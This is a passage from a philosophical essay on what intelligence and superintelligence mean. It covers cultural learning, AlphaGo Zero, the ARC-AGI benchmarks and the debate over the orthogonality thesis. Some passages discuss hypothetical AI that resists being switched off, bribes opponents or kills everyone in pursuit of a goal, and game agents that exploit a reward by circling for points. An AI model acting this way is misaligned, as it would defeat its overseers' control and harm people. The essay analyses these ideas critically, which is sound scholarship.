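The opposite case, a human brain without a normal upbringing, is harder to study. Chollet's wild children are poor evidence, because many had suffered severe neglect and some may have had disabilities before they were abandoned. Charles Nelson and colleagues (2007) ran a controlled experiment in Bucharest, randomly assigning 136 young children in bleak state institutions either to stay or to move to foster families. At four and a half, the foster children had an average IQ of 81, compared with 73 for those who stayed and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. Because the assignment was random,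 the eight-point difference between the first two groups shows that a better social environment raises measured intelligence. The children who stayed still lived among people who spoke, so the study cannot show what would happen to a child with no society.

Some basic abilities depend on specific parts of a culture. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with gestures of their own. They had jobs and handled money, but when they had to match a set of more than three objects, their answers were only approximately right. A five-year-old who has learned to count does better. People apparently need a counting system to think exactly about larger numbers, and almost everyone learns one from other people.

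### Skills that small societies lose

If culture stores much of human intelligence, a society that loses some of its cultural knowledge should become less capable even though its members' brains have not changed. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has collected such cases. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland. Afterwards nobody in the group knew how to make kayaks, fish spears or bows, and they went without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them again.

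Henrich's best-known case is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, a few thousand people lived there with one of the simplest sets of tools ever recorded. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, and that their descendants gave up both.

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), Henrich offers a model of how this could happen. Everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most copies fall short of the original, but a few turn out better. The change in skill from one generation to the next is:

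Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short, β is how much copies vary, and N is the number of people learning. A larger group makes more attempts, so it is more likely to produce a copy that is better than the original. If α is five times β, as it might be for a fairly easy skill, a group of about 84 people can maintain the skill. If α is eight times β, the group needs nearly 1,700 people, and a smaller one will get steadily worse at the skill.

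Critics dispute both the model and its use. Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that the model's result depends on its assumptions about copying, for example that learners can identify and imitate the most skilled person. They also find little evidence that population size explains changes in ancient technology. Dwight Read suggests that hunter-gatherers make elaborate tools where food is hard to get, and that Tasmanians may have had little need for them. Fishing, for example, may not have been worth the effort for people who could hunt seals.

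In Henrich's favour, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten island societies in the Pacific and found that those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But ten societies are a small sample, and the Tasmanian case remains uncertain. The Polar Inuit are better evidence for Henrich, because they lost tools they plainly still needed and took them up again as soon as someone showed them how. The loss and recovery are consistent with skills depending causally on culture, but they don't show that a kayak-maker's skill exists outside the kayak-maker, since the skill disappeared with the people who had it.

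### Go without human games

Yudkowsky's main counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without inherited human knowledge. Human players learn from teachers and from centuries of recorded games. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had also started from a large collection of human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and random play.

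AlphaGo Zero has a neural network that estimates, for any position, which moves are promising and who is likely to win. Before each move, the program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, which usually leads it to a better move than the network's first guess. After each game, the program adjusts the network so that its guesses come closer to the moves the search chose and its forecasts closer to the actual result. The improved network then guides a better search in the next game. The program played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. It discovered many of the standard opening sequences that people use, and eventually used some new ones more often.

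This refutes the claim that superhuman skill in a field requires human knowledge of it. It is weaker evidence on whether experience is necessary. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 182,500, and the program played about 27 times that many in three days. It replaced a community's experience with its own, which it could gather very quickly.

This was possible in Go because a computer can simulate the game perfectly. The rules never change, every game has a clear winner, and losing does no harm. Medicine has no such simulator, and mistakes there harm patients. Yudkowsky asks why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass human reasoning and science as AlphaGo Zero surpassed human Go. One answer is that nobody has a program that marks scientific theories right or wrong in a fraction of a second. That answer is weakest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where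 a computer can check many results.

Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to find them in KataGo, a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by playing itself. Their program won more than 97 per cent of games by letting KataGo surround its stones and then quietly surrounding KataGo's. Amateurs who learned this method could also beat KataGo.

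### Intelligence as the efficiency of learning

Chollet drew his own conclusion from programs of this kind. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because engineers can buy it, either by writing their own knowledge into a program or by giving it enormous amounts of practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out an average over different ways of training the system, his formula is:

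Intelligence = average over tasks of [w · G / (P + E)]

The weight w is the value someone places on skill at the task. G is the difficulty of generalising, the share of the solution that the training examples do not supply. P, for priors, is the share that the system had before it started, and E is the relevant information it receives while learning. Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate G, P or E exactly.

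Suppose two students reach the same standard on a task with a G of 0.6 and a weight of 1, and both start with a P of 0.1. The first needs an E of 0.2, so she scores 0.6/0.3, or 2. The second has to hear the same lessons repeatedly, so his E is 1.1 and he scores 0.5. By this definition she is four times as intelligent as he is, though they are equally skilled.

A machine could therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition but not very intelligent by Chollet's, if it needed vast amounts of practice to become superhuman in every field. Which definition matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a machine to design medicines, or fears what it might do, should care about its skill. How efficiently the machine learns matters more when it faces something new.

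Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as that objects persist and can be counted. The test is therefore designed to assess individual minds with as little reliance on culture as possible, although Chollet had argued two years earlier that individual minds achieve little without culture. The two positions are compatible because how quickly someone learns is different from what their society gives them to learn.

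People find the puzzles easy. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report that Chollet co-wrote. Machines struggled for years. The best entry in the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 per cent, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). OpenAI's o3 model reached 87.5 per cent in December 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, stayed difficult for machines for less than two years. Its best competition score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in December 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

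ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, is closer to Chollet's definition because it measures efficiency directly. It consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people take on their first attempt (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best verified score was 0.51 per cent in March and 7.78 per cent in July. By December, the score depended heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what the model can remember.

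| Model | Standard harness | Company's own adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model using the standard harness carries forward only the notes it writes, while a model using the adapter also keeps its earlier reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* had argued for keeping this reasoning, after a model that had settled an old conjecture in mathematics did badly on the benchmark's games.

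*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the score to the software around the model. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, has good reason to worry about this. According to The Decoder, the foundation keeps custom harnesses off its main leaderboard so that it measures the model's intelligence and not that of the engineers who built the harness. But Astra's harness supplies no knowledge of the games. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and few people would call memory an outside aid.

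The disagreement resembles the one over Otto's notebook, and Chollet took a side in his 2017 essay by counting people's tools as part of their intelligence. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, presents a system that relies on something like a notebook, writing the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out into files that it consults later. With an openly available model and no internet connection, it scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

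According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. In these games, then, a machine without a body now learns more efficiently than most people. The comparison leaves out what the model learned before it started, some of which Chollet's formula would count under P. The score also does not measure how far a machine exceeds people, because a system gets no extra credit for beating the human standard.

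TechRadar's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026) repeated his complaint that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. He said this in 2024, before o3, so it is a poor guide to his current views. The ARC Prize Foundation's position is a better guide. In September 2026 the foundation still defined AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and it treats its tests as a measure of the remaining gap.

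ARC Prize now says that gap is in invention. Faisal reports that the organisation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Choosing a human standard will be harder for such a test than for a puzzle. If Chollet was right in 2017 that people invent things mainly by building on their civilisation, the score of one person working alone will understate what people can do.

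## 2020 to 2024: whether skill at reaching goals can itself be the goal

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the goal of each game, but the designers have already chosen it, and the score does not depend on whether it was worth reaching. The usual definitions of intelligence in AI also leave out whether a goal is worth reaching. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure, for example, adds up the rewards an agent can expect, regardless of what earns them. Between 2020 and 2024, several philosophers and computer scientists questioned this view, asking why anyone should want as much intelligence as possible if it is only skill at finding means.

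### The paperclip machine

In 2012 Bostrom put forward the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. A woman saving for a holiday wants the money only to pay for the holiday, so the money is not a final goal. "Orthogonal" is a geometry term for lines at right angles, such as the two axes of a graph, where a point can be far along one axis and anywhere on the other.

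Under the orthogonality thesis, agents that differ in intelligence could have the same goal, and equally capable agents could have very different goals. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) illustrate the first half with chess programs, which differ greatly in strength but all have the same goal. They take the words "more or less" in the thesis to allow for odd exceptions, such as an agent whose goal is to become less intelligent.

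Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole world into paperclips, including the people, because their bodies contain matter it can use. It does not need to hate or misunderstand them to do this.

The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not imply that anyone will build such a machine. Bostrom uses it as a warning. It also matters to anyone who wants a superintelligence, because if the thesis is true, knowing that a machine is superintelligent does not show whether its existence would be good.

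### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, argue that the usual case for an AI catastrophe relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Their argument has six steps:

1. The case for catastrophe has two premises. One is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The other is the orthogonality thesis, which allows such an AI to have a goal that is fatal to people.
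2. In the premise about superintelligence, "intelligence" has to mean general intelligence, the broad range of mental abilities that people have, because writers describe superintelligence as more of the same.
3. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" has to mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goals one has. An agent with general intelligence could examine its goals and change them.
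4. Two premises that use a word in different senses cannot jointly support a conclusion. (Feathers are light and nothing light is dark, but some feathers are dark.)
5. If "intelligence" has the same meaning in both premises, at least one of them is false.
6. The case for catastrophe therefore fails.

Müller and Cannon defend the fifth step by trying each meaning of "intelligence" in turn. They first take the word to mean general intelligence throughout. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. Someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. An intellect far beyond ours should be able to do the same, so on this reading the orthogonality thesis would need much better support than it has.

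Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout. AlphaZero has plenty of that at chess, but it threatens no one because it deals only with the board. A more dangerous program would have to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon imagine one whose goal is to win at Go. It might realise that it could bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. They ask why a program that can work this out would never conclude that killing everyone is bad. Any line between the two kinds of thought seems arbitrary to them.

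None of this makes superintelligence incoherent. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, each in its own sense, so they accept that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect. If they are right, such an AI would be less dangerous than Bostrom fears, because it could reconsider a terrible goal. They still think AI with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

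### Knowing what is right without caring

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Müller and Cannon within months. His paper *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) argues that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligence could reason about ethics better than any person, but thinks it might remain unmoved by that reasoning.

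His main reason is that an agent can judge a new goal only by its present one. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal and a thousand if it switches to protecting forests. It still judges outcomes by the number of paperclips, so it keeps its goal. In symbols, an agent with goal G will adopt another goal G′ only if V_G(G′) > V_G(G), where V_G(X) is how well things would go, judged by G, if the agent had goal X.

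Sometimes the inequality holds. In Häggström's example, a far more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip machine and every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip machine agrees, the more powerful machine offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The paperclip machine changes its goal at once, because doing so leads to more paperclips.

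Häggström expects that the machine could also understand moral arguments. It could work out that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the total of pleasure minus suffering. But its goal includes neither consideration, so it would have no reason to stop. Dung (2024) defends the same distinction between understanding morality and caring about it in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* On his account, a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and not care what it ought to do. Similarly, a lawyer can explain a religion's marriage rules perfectly and have no wish to follow them.

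Both premises can use "intelligence" to mean excellent performance in every field, including moral reasoning, which answers the charge that the argument changes the word's meaning halfway through. The orthogonality thesis then claims that such performance does not determine what an agent wants.

It is harder to say whether that claim is true. People are the only known example of general intelligence, and they do seem to change their final goals. Häggström suggests that they do this out of confusion, trying out one goal after another because they don't know clearly what they want. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. Hunger strikers are hard to reconcile with this suggestion, since they refuse food for a cause they may have taken up only recently.

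The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-maximising machine couldn't simply see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. He admits that this answer is partly circular. It assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed goal of that kind, which is what the dispute is about.

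He also says he would be wrong if there were objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would be moved to act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). A superintelligence would then give up paperclips for whatever morality requires. Philosophers are divided on these claims. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism.

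Dung doubts that internalism would help. Internalists usually accept that a person can discuss morality brilliantly without being motivated to be good, but they deny that such a person is making genuine moral judgements. They could say the same of a machine that declared killing wrong and then killed everyone, but saying so would not make the machine any less dangerous.

He finds some positive evidence for the orthogonality thesis in reinforcement learning, in which engineers choose a reward and a program learns to collect as much of it as possible. Engineers can train programs to excel at collecting very different rewards, including pointless ones. Some programs trained to maximise the score in a video game have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as the designers intended. Dung leaves open whether engineers could teach a very wide range of real-world skills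 with any reward they liked. Heylighen now believes that language models, in learning from people, take on some of their values. If a machine can acquire a very wide range of real-world skills only in this way, its skills would restrict its goals.

Bostrom's 1998 definition also poses a problem because it lists general wisdom among the fields in which a superintelligence excels. Most people would not call someone wise who knew what a wise person would do but always did something else. If wisdom includes choosing good ends, the paperclip machine is not superintelligent. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis therefore have to count only the ability to recognise a wise choice. That keeps the definition clear, but it means a machine could be superintelligent without being worth having. If the definition also requires good ends, a superintelligence would be worth having, but its builders would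 have to give it good goals as well as great skill.

### "Pure intelligence"

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a mind can consist of skill plus a goal. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists four fallacies that make researchers overconfident. The last is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, which she thinks encourages people to imagine a "pure intelligence" without emotions or a body that needs food and sleep. She argues that human intelligence is a closely connected system that includes emotions, desires, a sense of self and a common-sense understanding of the world. It isn't clear to her that anyone could separate the reasoning from the rest.

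Mitchell objects that Bostrom's paperclip story and an example of Russell's both seem to assume a machine could be superintelligent without basic common sense. In Russell's example, a superintelligent climate system has the job of restoring carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and decides to eliminate people.

Häggström's distinction answers part of this objection, since the climate system might know that nobody wanted to die and still act on its instruction. But Mitchell's point about connected abilities concerns how a mind could come to know so much. Dung discusses a more specific version of this point by the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, removing the second ability might damage the first. Railton claims only that the two abilities may be hard to separate,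 not that every possible superintelligence would be moral.

Brain injuries give some idea of what human intelligence is like with much less emotion. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but he felt little emotion and made such poor decisions that he could not keep a job. His case supports Mitchell's view that emotions matter for managing one's life, but it also shows that a person can have much less emotion and keep much of what intelligence tests measure. Elliot's brain had developed with emotions, so his difficulties do not show that a machine built without them would make the same mistakes.

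Mitchell says that psychology and neuroscience offer no support for the idea of a purely rational mind, but she does not say that they rule one out. Their lack of support is a good reason to distrust anyone who assumes that intelligence can be neatly separated from the rest of human psychology. It leaves open whether engineers could build an intelligence that never had those other parts.

### What a definition leaves to choice

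*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) sorts definitions of human-level AI by the choices their authors make, and argues that these choices depend on what people value as well as on technical facts. A later paper on AGI by Blili-Hamelin compares intelligence with health.

They call one such choice the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. They treat it as much the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but one can be true without the other, because the instrumentality thesis is about what the word "intelligence" covers and the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. For example, Dung's superintelligence, which reasons superbly about ethics and ignores the results, fits the orthogonality thesis even if skill in judging goals counts as part of intelligence.

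The researchers suggest an alternative in which intelligence includes working out which goals are worth pursuing. A machine with this kind of intelligence could object to its instructions. They borrow an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson about village groups set up to protect forests in India and Nepal. Women used the forests most, but some groups admitted only one member from each household, usually a man, and held meetings when women had housework to do. As a result, these groups protected the forests less fairly and less efficiently. Carrying out the men's plan more cleverly would not have helped much, because the plan left out what the women knew and needed. The groups had to let more people help decide what to aim for.

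Individualism is another choice, and it takes two forms. Ontological individualism is the assumption that intelligence belongs to single people or machines, not to groups. Methodological individualism is the practice of testing each person or machine by itself. A company can adopt either without the other. Most AI tests use models working alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suspect this is one reason systems cause unexpected harm once people start using them.

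Critics often accuse writers on superintelligence of making all these assumptions together, but *Unsocial Intelligence* shows that Bostrom makes only some of them.

| Choice | Bostrom's position in 2014 | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intelligence is skill at reaching goals | It includes judging which goals are worthwhile |
| Individuals | Groups can be intelligent, even humanity as a whole | Only single people or machines can |
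| Generality | General intelligence is not required | An intelligent machine must be good at everything |
| Human-like processes | Only performance matters | The machine must be conscious, or learn like a child |
| Measurement | Some useful concepts are very hard to measure | A definition should include only what tests can measure |

Bostrom's position on generality is consistent with his definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest but does not say what sort of abilities must produce it. Thousands of specialised programs might together meet the definition, just as a hospital can treat almost any illness although no single doctor there can. A critic who assumes superintelligence must be one all-purpose brain is therefore attacking a narrower idea than Bostrom's.

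In the classification, embodiment is a choice about which tasks matter. Researchers at Google DeepMind left physical tasks out of their 2023 scheme for grading progress towards AGI and did not explain why. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak had proposed a physical test, in which a machine goes into an unfamiliar American home and makes coffee. *Unsocial Intelligence* treats the preference for mental work over physical work as a value judgement.

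This lets critics argue that a body matters without any theory of how thinking works. A good nurse can turn a patient in bed without hurting him, and a good plumber can find a leak behind a wall. If such work is among the domains that interest people, a machine without some sort of body will do badly at it. Someone who calls a program on a server superintelligent has therefore probably decided that a great deal of skilled work doesn't count. The argument doesn't show that a body is part of intelligence, and engineers could answer it by giving the machine a robot body.

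### Old rankings and a new adjective

Some critics worry more about the history of the word "intelligence" than about what its definitions leave out. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) describes how people have used the idea to justify power. Aristotle argued that those with more reason should rule those with less, and that some people were slaves by nature. European colonisers later claimed that superior intellect entitled them to other people's land. The word came into wide use with the eugenics movement, which wanted to control who had children. In 1923, the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham declared that his analysis of US Army intelligence tests from the First World War revealed a ranking of races. He later admitted that the analysis was baseless.

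Cave thinks this history still affects how people imagine AI. Anyone who has absorbed the idea that the more intelligent are entitled to rule will expect a more intelligent machine to take over. He adds that affluent white men are prominent among those who voice this fear, and that they have the most to lose if intelligence confers the right to rule and machines are more intelligent than they are.

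This may explain why a story is popular, but it does not show that the story is false. Good and Bostrom worry that a machine might be able to take control, whether or not anybody thinks it has the right to. Cave does not propose abandoning the word "intelligence", and he takes no side on the science of intelligence testing. His history is most useful against the exaggeration, written by Stephen Hawking and three other scientists in 2014, that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence. Cave replies that even Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", credited zeal and hard work too, and that intelligence tests do not measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. If achievement depends on all of these, more intelligence may bring less than the scientists hoped.

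In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to calling AI "superhuman". She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver" when it lacked conscious self-reflection, empathy and moral intelligence. She believes the label hides what matters most to people about being human.

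"Superhuman" can mean better than people at something, or it can mean more than a person. A crane has superhuman strength in the first sense, and nobody thinks less of builders because of it. Bostrom's definition uses only the first meaning, since it sets consciousness aside. Vallor's complaint is fair when a company or a newspaper shifts from the first meaning to the second.

She also points to fields in which the two meanings are hard to separate. A dying man may want to talk to somebody who will also die one day. No machine can outperform a person at that unless it is mortal, however well it chooses its words. "Virtually all" allows for a few such exceptions. Their number depends on how often people want a job done by someone who feels something, and not just done well.

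### Health and wealth

A goal can express somebody's values, or be only a means to something else, and still be coherent. Health and wealth are such goals, so neither feature shows that superintelligence is an incoherent goal.

Health remains a workable goal because people agree about many cases. Some deaf people don't regard deafness as a medical problem, and no blood test could show that they are wrong, but almost everyone agrees that cholera is bad. People also agree about some of the work they want from AI, such as diagnosing cancer early, but they agree much less about other fields in Bostrom's definition. If two political parties disagree about what good leadership looks like, they will also disagree about whether a machine is better at it than any human leader. The dependence on values makes superintelligence an unclear goal in those fields, but not in all of them.

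Aristotle remarked in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that wealth is only a means. People still sensibly want it before they know what they will spend it on. Häggström notes that writers on AI risk expect machines with very different final goals to seek greater abilities for much the same reason.

But the comparison with wealth breaks down for an agent that pursues goals. Money can sit in the bank until its owner thinks of a use for it, but such an agent has some goal from the moment it starts to act. Its builders therefore can't acquire the intelligence first and choose the purpose later. They have to choose a goal beforehand or accept whatever goal the training produces. Unlike money, which serves whoever holds it, the agent's skill also serves the agent's own goals. The comparison works better for a system that only answers questions, because the people who ask them can supply the goals.

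### Too much intelligence or too little purpose

Some people want to expand AI quickly, in spite of the energy it uses, in the hope that a superintelligence will then solve problems such as climate change. *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a collection edited by Fay, Hoffmann and Flöther (2025), includes a chapter that presents them with a dilemma, *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*

The chapter starts with the observation that bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees are good at different things, and each does well enough in its own surroundings. Extra abilities can be a burden, because they use energy and bring in more information to sort through. So intelligence has many dimensions, and anyone who wants a superintelligence has to say which of them it should excel in.

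One answer is that a superintelligence would have every ability at its maximum. Such a system might solve any solvable problem, but nobody knows how to build one, and it would need so much computing that a plan for the climate, for example, might arrive too late. To be useful on human timescales, a system must ignore most information and concentrate on what matters for the task.

The other answer is a more limited system, better than people at whatever the task requires. Its builders then have to know what those requirements are. Enthusiasts seldom explain how better "scientific creativity" or "social skills" would solve climate change. Much of the difficulty is getting huge numbers of people to act against their short-term interests in ways they find morally acceptable. Builders who limit a system to make it practical may also accidentally remove an ability that the solution needs.

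The argument about maximal systems applies to AIXI, which would never finish its first calculation, but not to superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. His definition requires performance far above the human level, and performance normally includes finishing in time, so a doctor who makes a perfect diagnosis after the patient has died has not performed well. A system can also learn what to ignore without anyone specifying it in advance, as AlphaZero did with chess moves.

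The argument about limited systems is harder to answer. It means that "build a superintelligence" is an incomplete plan for solving any particular problem, because someone still has to say what the system is for. It does not make superintelligence impossible or incoherent.

Stating the purpose may become harder as the system improves. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it obeyed and did not take its instructions too literally. Ants that could give orders to a person might ask her for crumbs, but they could not ask her to stop the council from spraying the garden, because they do not know the council exists. People could ask the system to suggest its own uses, but they would then have to choose among options that they understood only through the system's explanations.

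## 2022 to 2026: what AI has done without a body

By December 2026, AI systems without bodies had helped settle some of the best-known open problems in mathematics and physics. In the years before, several philosophers and scientists had argued that such systems could not be truly intelligent. Some meant intelligence as performance (what a machine can do), while others meant agency (having goals of one's own) or consciousness. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only performance, so only an argument about performance could show that no machine will ever meet it.

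### Coping with what computers cannot predict

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith made a detailed argument about performance in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They start from the fact that computers cannot predict many natural systems for long, because small errors in describing the starting conditions grow large. If an error of one millimetre doubles every hour, it exceeds a kilometre after 20 hours, and measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten hours. People nevertheless manage to live in a world full of such systems.

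The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, restates the argument in three premises:

1. Computers cannot model certain complex systems accurately enough for anyone to rely on the results.
2. People cope.
3. If brains are computers, people cope if and only if their brains model some of those systems (the ones around them) that accurately.

Landgrebe and Smith think that brains are not computers, and that people cope by "coupling" with their surroundings, so that each continuously affects the other. A standard example of coupling is the governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows down, they drop and the valve opens again. This keeps the engine at a steady speed without anything calculating what to do. But an electronic controller can do the same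 job by measuring the speed and calculating how far to open the valve, so the governor example doesn't show that a system that calculates cannot cope.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument but objects that "cope" is ambiguous. If it means doing as well as someone with reliable models of all these systems, the second premise is false, because storms, epidemics and stock-market crashes regularly surprise people. If it means something easier, such as staying alive and getting most things done, the third premise is false, because a computer can manage that with imperfect models. A weather forecast is useless for a day two months away, but a farmer can use one to decide whether to cut the hay tomorrow, and forecasters can run it again in the morning.

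This answers the argument as Simon states it. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that people cope at some intermediate level that computers cannot reach, but they would then need evidence about particular tasks.

Their other argument is that the brain is one of these unpredictable systems, so no computer could emulate it. If so, Chalmers would lose one of his main reasons for expecting human-level AI. Simon replies that emulating a brain can mean either reproducing everything that one particular brain will do or running a system that works the way human brains do, and that a computer might be unable to do the first but still do the second. He calls this the Argument from Synthetic Music. A synthesiser can play a violin part without predicting every vibration of any actual violin. The systems that proved theorems in 2026 were not simulated brains in either sense, so the argument about emulation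 does not apply to them.

### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes a different case against intelligent machines, based on three biological differences between organisms and algorithms. First, an organism makes itself, as when a cell keeps producing the proteins and membranes it consists of, and this gives it its own goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned. Second, an organism's physical workings and genetic code are inseparable, whereas engineers keep software separate from hardware. Third, an organism lives in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading and problems are not defined in advance, while an algorithm, in Jaeger's view, has only a "small world" of explicit data.

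Most of Jaeger's argument is about agency. A bacterium swims towards food for its own sake, while a self-driving car goes where somebody has sent it. But having a goal set by someone else need not make the work worse, since an accountant who dislikes the job can still get the sums right. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks.

But he also calls artificial superintelligence "an unrealistic myth", a conclusion that requires a claim about performance. He lists seven features of general intelligence and argues that algorithms can deal with only three: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The other four are common sense, setting one's own goals, handling ambiguity and finding new ways to represent what one knows.

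Setting one's own goals is a matter of agency, but people can test the other three. Current language models readily explain why "the chicken is ready to eat" has two meanings, and they usually work out from the context which one a speaker intends. Jaeger would call this mimicry, because he thinks an algorithm handles only relations between symbols. But good enough mimicry still helps someone who needs the sentence explained, and Bostrom's definition counts it. The point about large worlds is harder to dismiss. A new head teacher at a failing school has to find out what is wrong before she can fix it, and success at well-defined problems doesn't show that a machine could do that.

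Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, ties intelligence even more closely to life. He points out that an organism's main product is itself, whereas people build machines to produce something else. He sees embodiment as a history of relations with an environment, shaped by natural selection, so connecting a program to cameras and motors cannot embody it. He adds that intelligence was originally the capacity to survive and breed, and that AI researchers narrowed it to the problem-solving skills modern societies value. He says abstractions such as "superintelligence" still "lack coherent meaning".

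The origin of a concept does not determine what it can apply to. A century ago, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, but nobody now concludes from this that machines cannot calculate. Bruiger's complaint about narrowness is fairer, but Bostrom's definition explicitly refers to the domains that interest people, so a skill can count even if it does not matter to other animals.

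Bruiger also calls the concept of AGI self-contradictory. People want a machine that exceeds them and needs no supervision, but also a tool that stays under their control, and he doubts that they can have both. This is a problem for an organisation that wants an obedient superintelligence, but it does not make the idea of superintelligence contradictory, since a superintelligence that refused to serve anyone would still be superintelligent. Bruiger allows that there may be a narrow margin in which a machine is highly capable but not fully autonomous. He leaves open whether a machine could be generally intelligent without being conscious.

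### Twenty-three requirements

Subhomoy Bakshi, of a law firm in New Delhi, made a broader case in July 2026 in *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026). The paper defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. This definition concerns performance, and Bakshi keeps a requirement only if a system without it would fail in some significant class of domains. The paper draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and arrives at 23 requirements.

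Symbol grounding is the connection between words and the things they refer to. AI researchers ask whether a model's symbols connect to anything except other symbols. Anthropology suggests that people build their concepts by seeing and handling things. Courts and markets also depend on grounding, because a witness has to be talking about the same world as everyone else, and a market works badly if descriptions of goods are unrelated to the goods.

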